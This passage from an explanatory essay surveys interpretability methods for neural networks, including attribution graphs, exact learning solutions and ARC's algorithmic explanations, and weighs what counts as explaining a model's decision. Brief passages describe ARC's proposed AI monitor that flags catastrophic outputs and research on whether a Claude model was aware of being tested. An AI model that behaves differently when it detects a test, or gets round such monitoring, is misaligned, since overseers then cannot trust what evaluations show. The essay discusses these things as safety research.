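In another test, Golden took a matrix from the middle of a model processing "The Golden Gate" and mixed its effect into the processing of other prompts. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" by describing the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden regards this as evidence that the matrices capture meaning, but the evidence is limited. A matrix with one dominant output direction will push almost any input in that direction, and the paper shows only three examples of the test.

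Exact reconstruction is also easier than it may appear. For any non-zero input x and output y, the matrix y xᵀ/|x|² maps x exactly to y, regardless of how the model computed y. Golden's matrices are more informative because they follow the model's own operations, but they still depend on choices about what to hold constant. For example, Llama's feedforward layers multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. If these are 3 and 4, we can treat the result, 12, as 3 times a variable or as 4 times a variable. Both versions are exact, but they attribute the result to different parts of the input. Golden holds constant the quantity that acts as a gate.

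Researchers can also give up exactness to get a map that applies to many prompts. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The lens measures the effect of the model's internal activity on its eventual output, averaged over many contexts, according to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026). This average can reveal a general tendency but can miss what is unusual about a particular prompt.

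### Attribution graphs

Golden's map goes straight from the prompt to the output, while attribution graphs also show steps in between. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed these graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). The method first replaces the feedforward layers with a transcoder, a second network trained to give the same outputs using features. A feature is a usually inactive unit that ideally responds to one recognizable concept. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the feedforward output of that layer and every later layer.

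For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention weights and the divisors in normalisation constant, as Golden does, and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original output. The result matches the model exactly on that prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only for that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it.

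In this modified model, the total input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the tokens and the error terms. Each contribution is an arrow in the graph. A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the less important ones. By default this cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about ten and the explained behaviour by about 20 per cent.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using 30 million features. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. A more direct path from Dallas to Austin was also active.

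The researchers then tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model output other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model output "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than an exact sum, because the model responded to the changes as predicted from the graph.

Without error terms, the replacement is far less accurate. Ameisen and colleagues tested one with ten million features on a small 18-layer model, using prompts that the original model answered correctly but without great confidence. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's for only half of these prompts. In one of their example graphs, about 61 per cent of the influence from the prompt to the output followed paths that avoided error terms, compared with 37 per cent for the same prompt when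 each layer had its own transcoder.

They also changed features in both the modified model and the original, which have the same output before any change, to see whether the effects agreed. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over more layers, especially in the size of the effects.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from this quarter, and they write that even in these cases the findings cover only a small part of the model's mechanism. The estimate is their own judgement rather than a measured score, so it is hard to compare with results from other methods.

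### The missing part of attention

Many of the failures occur because the graphs take the attention weights as given. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier word "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt, but does not show how the model recognized 1945 as the right year.

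Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found a way to include part of this step. An attention score, before the softmax, is a product of one expression from the query token and one from the key token. If each expression is a sum of features, the product can be multiplied out:

(q1 + q2)(k1 + k2) = q1k1 + q1k2 + q2k1 + q2k2.

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. With a hundred active features on each side there would be 10,000 pairs, but a few often dominate. In the "Aunt Sally" example, some heads gave high scores to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When the researchers left out the feature for aunts' and uncles' names when calculating these heads' scores, the model suggested common names for aunts instead of "Sally". In the multiple-choice question, the important feature on the key side marked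 correct answers, and moving it to another option changed the model's choice.

This decomposition of the scores is exact if it includes an error term, but it doesn't cover the softmax, which makes a token's weight depend on the scores of all the other tokens too. The method can't automatically find the features that keep those other scores low. Kamath and colleagues also switched to a different kind of feature to track which heads carry information. The feedforward layers are no longer linear in these features, so some arrows may be valid only for very similar prompts.

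Other work simplifies attention itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to use far fewer attention connections. Explaining 90 per cent of the attribution then took about a sixteenth as many pairs of tokens and less than a third as many heads. As with the constrained picture networks, the simpler explanation applies to the model after extra training. Neuronpedia, an online platform for studying models' features, offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include attention features and show which pairs of features produce their attention scores.

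### Replications and larger models

Several groups have rebuilt the method for public models. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* tested it on GPT-2's ability to choose a number greater than a given one, which earlier researchers had analysed. The transcoder found interesting structure with little guidance, but there were signs that it divided the mechanism differently from the model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the method to Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images as well as text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) extended it to image generators.

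Progress on the unexplained remainder has been slower. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) proposes a better way to distribute active features across layers. Over 100 prompts, the share of influence that avoids error terms averaged 0.04 higher than with a separate transcoder for each layer and the same number of active features. A related score that gives partial credit was 0.008 higher.

It is also unclear how much transcoders add. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many transcoder features are nearly the same as single units in the original feedforward layers. Graphs can use those units directly, without training a transcoder. The paper did this for Gemma 3 27B after steering it towards expressing distress. A smaller Claude model then helped select units connected with distress or apology, so the result shows one chosen behaviour rather than everything the model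 did with the prompt.

A graph that includes every unit of the original feedforward layers needs no error terms, and all of the influence passes through known nodes. But such a graph is too large for anyone to read. In graphs with only 10 to 100 active nodes per token, Gemma Scope, an existing set of transcoders, captured more of the influence than the original units did, but another kind of transcoder did not.

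## Whether solving the equations explains the decision

A graph of every unit in a language model, or a formula with a thousand modes, can be an exact account of an answer that nobody can read. Whether such an account still explains the answer depends on what an explanation has to do.

In 1948, the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the conditions that preceded it. An exact solution fits this description well, because the network's equations serve as the laws and its weights and input as the conditions. But some deductions don't explain what they deduce. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre flagpole casts a ten-metre shadow. We can deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length, but the shadow is not the reason the pole is that tall. Many philosophers therefore add that an explanation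 should show how the outcome would have changed if something else had been different, a requirement James Woodward developed in a 2003 book.

People also disagree about how simple an explanation has to be, and for whom. A solution can be perfectly accurate without being simple.

### The exact solution as a complete explanation

Muller's group prioritizes accuracy. Liboni and colleagues write that current methods for explaining AI offer some rationale for a decision but do not necessarily reveal the network's inner workings. They consider a precise formula for the network's activity better than these methods. Western University (2025) quotes Budzinski as saying that this kind of understanding is crucial for AI systems that people can trust.

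The invented two-unit XOR gate is a fair test of this view. With both inputs on, the units have opposite phases and the output is off. If input Y were off, the phases would be equal and the output would be on. The solution proves that this difference persists at every later time. This fully explains why the gate is off and meets Woodward's requirement.

The formula by itself is less informative. Budzinski and colleagues use the same one-line formula for their XOR gate, memory and secret messages, changing only the inputs. Someone could use it to calculate any output of the gate without noticing that the gate works because its two inputs interfere. To see this, they would have to compare the results for the four combinations of inputs. In a larger network, finding the right comparison may take most of the effort. The segmentation network has the further problem that its formula ends before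 the step that assigns the labels.

A network's decision can also be explained without an exact solution. Budzinski and colleagues write that the precise path a trained recurrent network takes to a perceptual decision is hard to access mathematically. Mante and colleagues had no formula for this path in a network of this kind, but they could still explain why colour does not affect its choice under the motion cue. The recurrent connections undo colour's brief effect on the accumulated evidence. Knowing the exact path would add detail to this explanation but probably wouldn't change it.

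### Descriptions as long as the network

In 2019, Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argued that a trained network may have no compact description. A programmer can define a network that learns to recognize objects in fewer than 100 lines of code. After training, millions of weights hold what it has learned about many types of object. Lillicrap and Kording concluded that such a network is much easier to understand through the code that produced it than through its trained weights, and they conjectured that the same is true of brains. On this view, researchers should explain a network's architecture, training objective and learning rule.

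Some of what a network learns has no short formula. No rule leads from "Texas" to "Austin" or from "California" to "Sacramento", so a model that names state capitals has to store the pairs in some form. A short explanation can describe how the model looks up a capital, but it cannot replace the list. Much of what an image classifier stores about dogs or furniture may also have no short formula.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* applies this worry to large models. It argues that researchers want a description of a terabyte-sized model that is both highly detailed and short enough for a person to grasp, and that such a description may not exist. It adds that nobody has shown that a model's reasoning consists of steps a person could follow.

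The modular addition networks are a counterexample to the strongest version of this argument. Nanda and colleagues' short formula did the task better than the network it describes. However, addition already has a short rule, so it was plausible that the network would have a short description. A short rule for the task does not guarantee a short description of the network, since ARC still lacks a full account of its 432-parameter network for finding the second-largest number. For recognizing objects or continuing ordinary text, nobody knows a short rule.

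### A microprocessor as a test case

Two years before his paper with Lillicrap, Kording tested how much complete access to a system helps in understanding it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I, in a virtually identical version used in an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and mapped the connections of all its 3,510 transistors. The resulting simulation gave the state of every transistor at every moment and was accurate enough to run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

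Jonas and Kording then treated the chip like a brain. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for only one or two games. The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, which a particular game may or may not need while it starts up, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the chip contains *Donkey Kong* transistors.

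Other methods gave similarly misleading results. A few transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel, although the researchers knew that the five they showed had no direct role in setting that brightness. Different parts of the chip had their own rhythms, which were by-products of the computation. A statistical summary of all the transistors picked out the clock signal and the memory read-write signal, but this revealed little about how the chip processes information.

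We know what the methods missed because people designed the chip. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and changes a stored number or communicates with the outside world. An adder inside it consists of smaller adders, which consist of logic gates made of transistors. Electrical engineering students learn this description and can use it to explain any single step.

The study is good evidence that someone can have a perfect record of a system's parts and activity without understanding the system. It is weaker evidence that complicated systems have no compact description, because the chip has an excellent one that the methods failed to find. Jonas and Kording warn against generalizing too readily from a chip to a brain, and they note that the experiments with disabled transistors might have worked better if the chip had repeated a single operation.

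The chip is also a problem for the first position. People understand it thoroughly, but the engineers' description is not a solution of the chip's equations, because it gives no way to calculate what the screen will show after a million steps without going through every step.

### Solving the learning instead

The approach of explaining how a network learned is strongest when researchers can solve the equations of its training exactly. *Neural networks* (2023), an overview of deep learning theory, calls an exact solution for networks of any depth and any data "a gold standard of understanding". Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli found an exact solution for deep linear networks in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

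Suppose a linear network with one hidden layer is trained on a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Each item has its own input. The first output should be 1 for animals and −1 for plants. The second should be 1 for the canary, −1 for the salmon and 0 for the plants. The third should be 1 for the oak, −1 for the rose and 0 for the animals.

These data contain three modes, each a pattern across the inputs paired with a pattern across the outputs. A mode's strength, s, measures how much of the data it accounts for. The distinction between animals and plants has a strength of 2, because it involves all four items. The other two distinctions each involve two items and have a strength of √2, or about 1.41.

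For each mode, the network has one effective weight, a, into the hidden layer and another, b, out of it. What it has learned about the mode is the product u = ab. Training changes a in proportion to b(s − ab) and b in proportion to a(s − ab). Each weight therefore learns faster when the other is larger. If the two start equal, they stay equal, and

du/dt = 2u(s − u)/τ,

where t counts passes through the data and τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. The solution is

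u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u0),

where u0 is the starting value of u. With a learning rate of 0.01 and u0 = 0.001, the network has learned the following share of each distinction:

| Passes through the data | Animal or plant | Bird or fish, and tree or flower |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1% |
| 200 | 60% | 17% |
| 300 | 99% | 77% |
| 400 | 100% | 98% |

The formula explains why training can seem stuck and then improve suddenly. Growth is proportional to u, so it is almost invisible while u is tiny. The time needed to learn a mode is roughly inversely proportional to its strength. The network gets halfway to the stronger distinction after 190 passes and halfway to the weaker ones after 256.

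The formula assumes that the starting weights line up with the modes, so that the modes do not compete. Saxe and colleagues tested it on a task with 32 input patterns, each with 1,000 output features. The formula was a reasonable approximation even for linear networks that started from small random weights, and for tanh networks on the same task. They expected the tanh result to depend on the task, because a tanh network is nearly linear only while its weights are small.

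The theory also led to practical advice on choosing starting weights. Saxe and colleagues predicted that extra layers need not slow learning much if the starting weights don't stretch signals in some directions and shrink them in others. Random orthogonal matrices have this property because they preserve all lengths. In tests on handwritten digits, linear networks starting from these matrices needed about the same number of training passes regardless of depth, while networks with ordinary random weights took longer as depth increased.

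### Why it learned and why it answered

In the example, the learning solution even explains individual outputs. After 200 passes, the network's first two outputs are 0.60 and 0.17 for the canary, and 0.60 and −0.17 for the salmon. The network separates both animals clearly from the plants but barely from each other, because the distinction between the two animals is weaker and takes longer to learn.

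The solution can also explain a permanent mistake. A network with a single hidden unit can learn only one mode, and Saxe and colleagues show that the only stable outcome of training is for it to learn the strongest one. The trained network then gives the outputs 1, 0 and 0 for both the canary and the salmon. The architecture, the data and the learning rule fully explain why the network confuses the two, much as Lillicrap and Kording would hope.

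This works because the finished network is linear. Once we know how much of each mode it has learned, we can calculate its output for any input with a single matrix. In a nonlinear network, we usually need separate explanations for why it learned something and why it gave a particular answer. For example, the cosine formula for modular addition explains why a network gives the right sum the highest score, while He and colleagues' theory of training explains why a unit uses one frequency and not another.

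The training code can also fail to show which mechanism a network learned. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in a network's design or its starting weights could determine whether it used the Clock, the Pizza or neither. Someone who knew only the architecture, the objective and the learning rule might not be able to tell which formula produced an answer. Adding the starting weights and the data would determine the formula in principle, but the explanation would then consist of repeating the whole training run. The 100 lines of code are short partly because they don't include the training images.

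### Newer solutions of learning

Later work has removed some of the restrictions on the 2013 solution. *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network* (Xu and Ziyin, 2025) solves the training equations for a linear network with one hidden layer of any width, starting from any weights. The solution applies whether the hidden representation changes during training or stays nearly the same, but it requires one-dimensional data.

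In *A Theory of Noisy Linear Recurrent Neural Network Learning Dynamics*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) studied recurrent networks whose units fluctuate at random, as neurons do. The networks learn to output a running total of their inputs, with older inputs counting less. Without noise, infinitely many sets of weights do this equally well. For instance, rotating the hidden state and adjusting the weights to match doesn't change any output, so the task doesn't determine which direction in the hidden state holds the total.

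Noise can settle the question. When the weights start small, each direction grows exponentially at its own rate. If we set both the network's natural decay and the desired fading to 1 and leave out any penalty on large weights, the rate is

√(n²/16 + 1/4) − n/4,

where n is the noise level in that direction. A direction with n = 1 grows at a rate of 0.31, and one with n = 4 at 0.12. After ten units of training time, the first has grown about 22-fold and the second about threefold, so the quieter direction soon dominates. All the weights then line up with it, and three numbers describe the rest of training. For a network of 100 units, these replace 10,200 separate weights.

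The theory explains well why a network stores its total in some units and not in others, which a solution of the finished network's activity cannot do. It also predicts that if the noise is too strong and the weights are limited in size, the network can do no better than ignore its input. But the theory does not explain why the network produces a particular output at a particular moment. With the weights fixed, an exact formula gives the average activity and its spread, but the activity at any moment varies around that average by chance.

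Recent theory of nonlinear networks tends to describe the result of training rather than its whole course. *FACT* (Adserà, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) examines a popular conjecture about how networks learn representations, which had empirical support but no theoretical basis. It starts from the conditions that the weights satisfy once training reaches an optimum.

A simple condition of this kind applies when training penalizes large weights. A weight stops changing when the effect of the training examples on it exactly balances the effect of the penalty. Its final value is then proportional to a sum with one term for each example, even in a nonlinear network. In principle, this lets us trace a weight back to the data that produced it. However, each term depends on the final weights of the whole network, so we can use the condition to check a solution, but it doesn't give us one.

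### Explanations for an algorithm

ARC avoids the problem of length by dropping the requirement that people understand the explanation. It expects neural networks to contain mathematical structures too complex for people to understand fully. It imagines an explanation in a formal language, possibly as large as the network and just as hard to read. An algorithm would use this explanation to predict the network's average behaviour. ARC contrasts this "full, algorithmic understanding" with the partial, human understanding that most other researchers want.

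This is less strange given the intended use. ARC describes a training scheme in which a second AI system labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or harmless. One part of the scheme searches for kinds of input that make a catastrophe more likely, and the other trains the model to make it less likely. Both parts need an estimate of a probability that may be far too small to measure by sampling, but neither needs anyone to read the reason for it. If finding the explanation took as much computation as training the model, the total computation would double, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

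The closest working example is cumulant propagation in random networks, which can track millions of numbers, far more than anyone would want to read. No comparable example exists for a trained network. The ten-parameter network that ARC regards as fully understood has an explanation that a person can work through by hand.

It is also hard to know when to trust an explanation that nobody can read. Researchers can check its estimates against sampling for common events, but not for extremely rare ones. Jonas and Kording found that pairs of transistors in a microprocessor were almost uncorrelated, yet treating the transistors as independent failed badly when they looked at 64 of them together. An explanation that leaves out such a connection could lead ARC's method to a confident wrong answer.

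ARC's standard might still cover individual decisions to some extent. If a network assesses loan applications, we could fix everything about one applicant except income, then compare the estimated average output for low incomes with that for high incomes. The difference would show how much income matters for this applicant. However, even if ARC's principle is true, its estimates are only guaranteed to be accurate on average over randomly chosen cases, so the estimate for an applicant who complains could be wrong.

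### Partial understanding

Other researchers doubt that anyone needs a full explanation, readable or not. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that its interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering over the previous year. The team now picks problems it considers directly relevant to making artificial general intelligence go well, and tracks its progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for those problems. It advises starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model or reading its written reasoning, and designing new ones only when these fail.

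Neel Nanda, who leads the team, also led the study that found the cosine formula for modular addition. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the podcast 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda now considers the most ambitious vision of the field "probably dead". In the interview, Nanda recommends probes as one of several methods that each add some confidence that a system is safe. Probes are simple classifiers that detect a certain kind of information in a model's internal activity.

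*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives an example of what simple methods can do. In Anthropic's research on whether a Claude Sonnet model was aware of being tested, adding a fixed pattern to the model's activity worked better than more complex methods. By this standard, solving a network's equations is worthwhile only if the solution does something that a probe or a prompt cannot.

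Leo Gao defends the opposite view in *An ambitious vision for interpretability*, a post from the same month. Gao argues that full understanding remains a worthwhile goal and that researchers are finding simpler circuits that match networks more rigorously. Understanding the mechanism can also help distinguish between hypotheses about a model that are otherwise hard to tell apart. A commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* adds that people can rarely predict how an important breakthrough will be useful; Newton, for example, could not have planned mechanics around its later applications.

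The history of the field gives some support to both sides. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists cases in which partial understanding improved AI systems. For example, the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue a sequence seen earlier in the text, led to better state space models. But the researchers who found induction heads were studying how transformers work, not trying to do well on a proxy task for state space models. Google DeepMind's approach allows such curiosity-driven projects if they have a time limit and end with a proxy task as a check.

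In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh objects that proxy tasks reward researchers for improving a measurement, whether or not they understand the model. On Yelp reviews, for example, adding up positive and negative words is almost as accurate as the recurrent network (an LSTM), so a proxy task based on accuracy would barely penalize the line attractor account for leaving out the effect of "not". Yet that account would wrongly explain why the network classified "The meal was not bad" as positive.

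A proxy task of negated phrases would expose the gap. The 2020 follow-up study used a similar artificial task, whose designers already suspected that word order mattered. The partial account is good enough to show which words decided the result for an ordinary review, but it is much less suited to finding kinds of failure that nobody has thought to test for.
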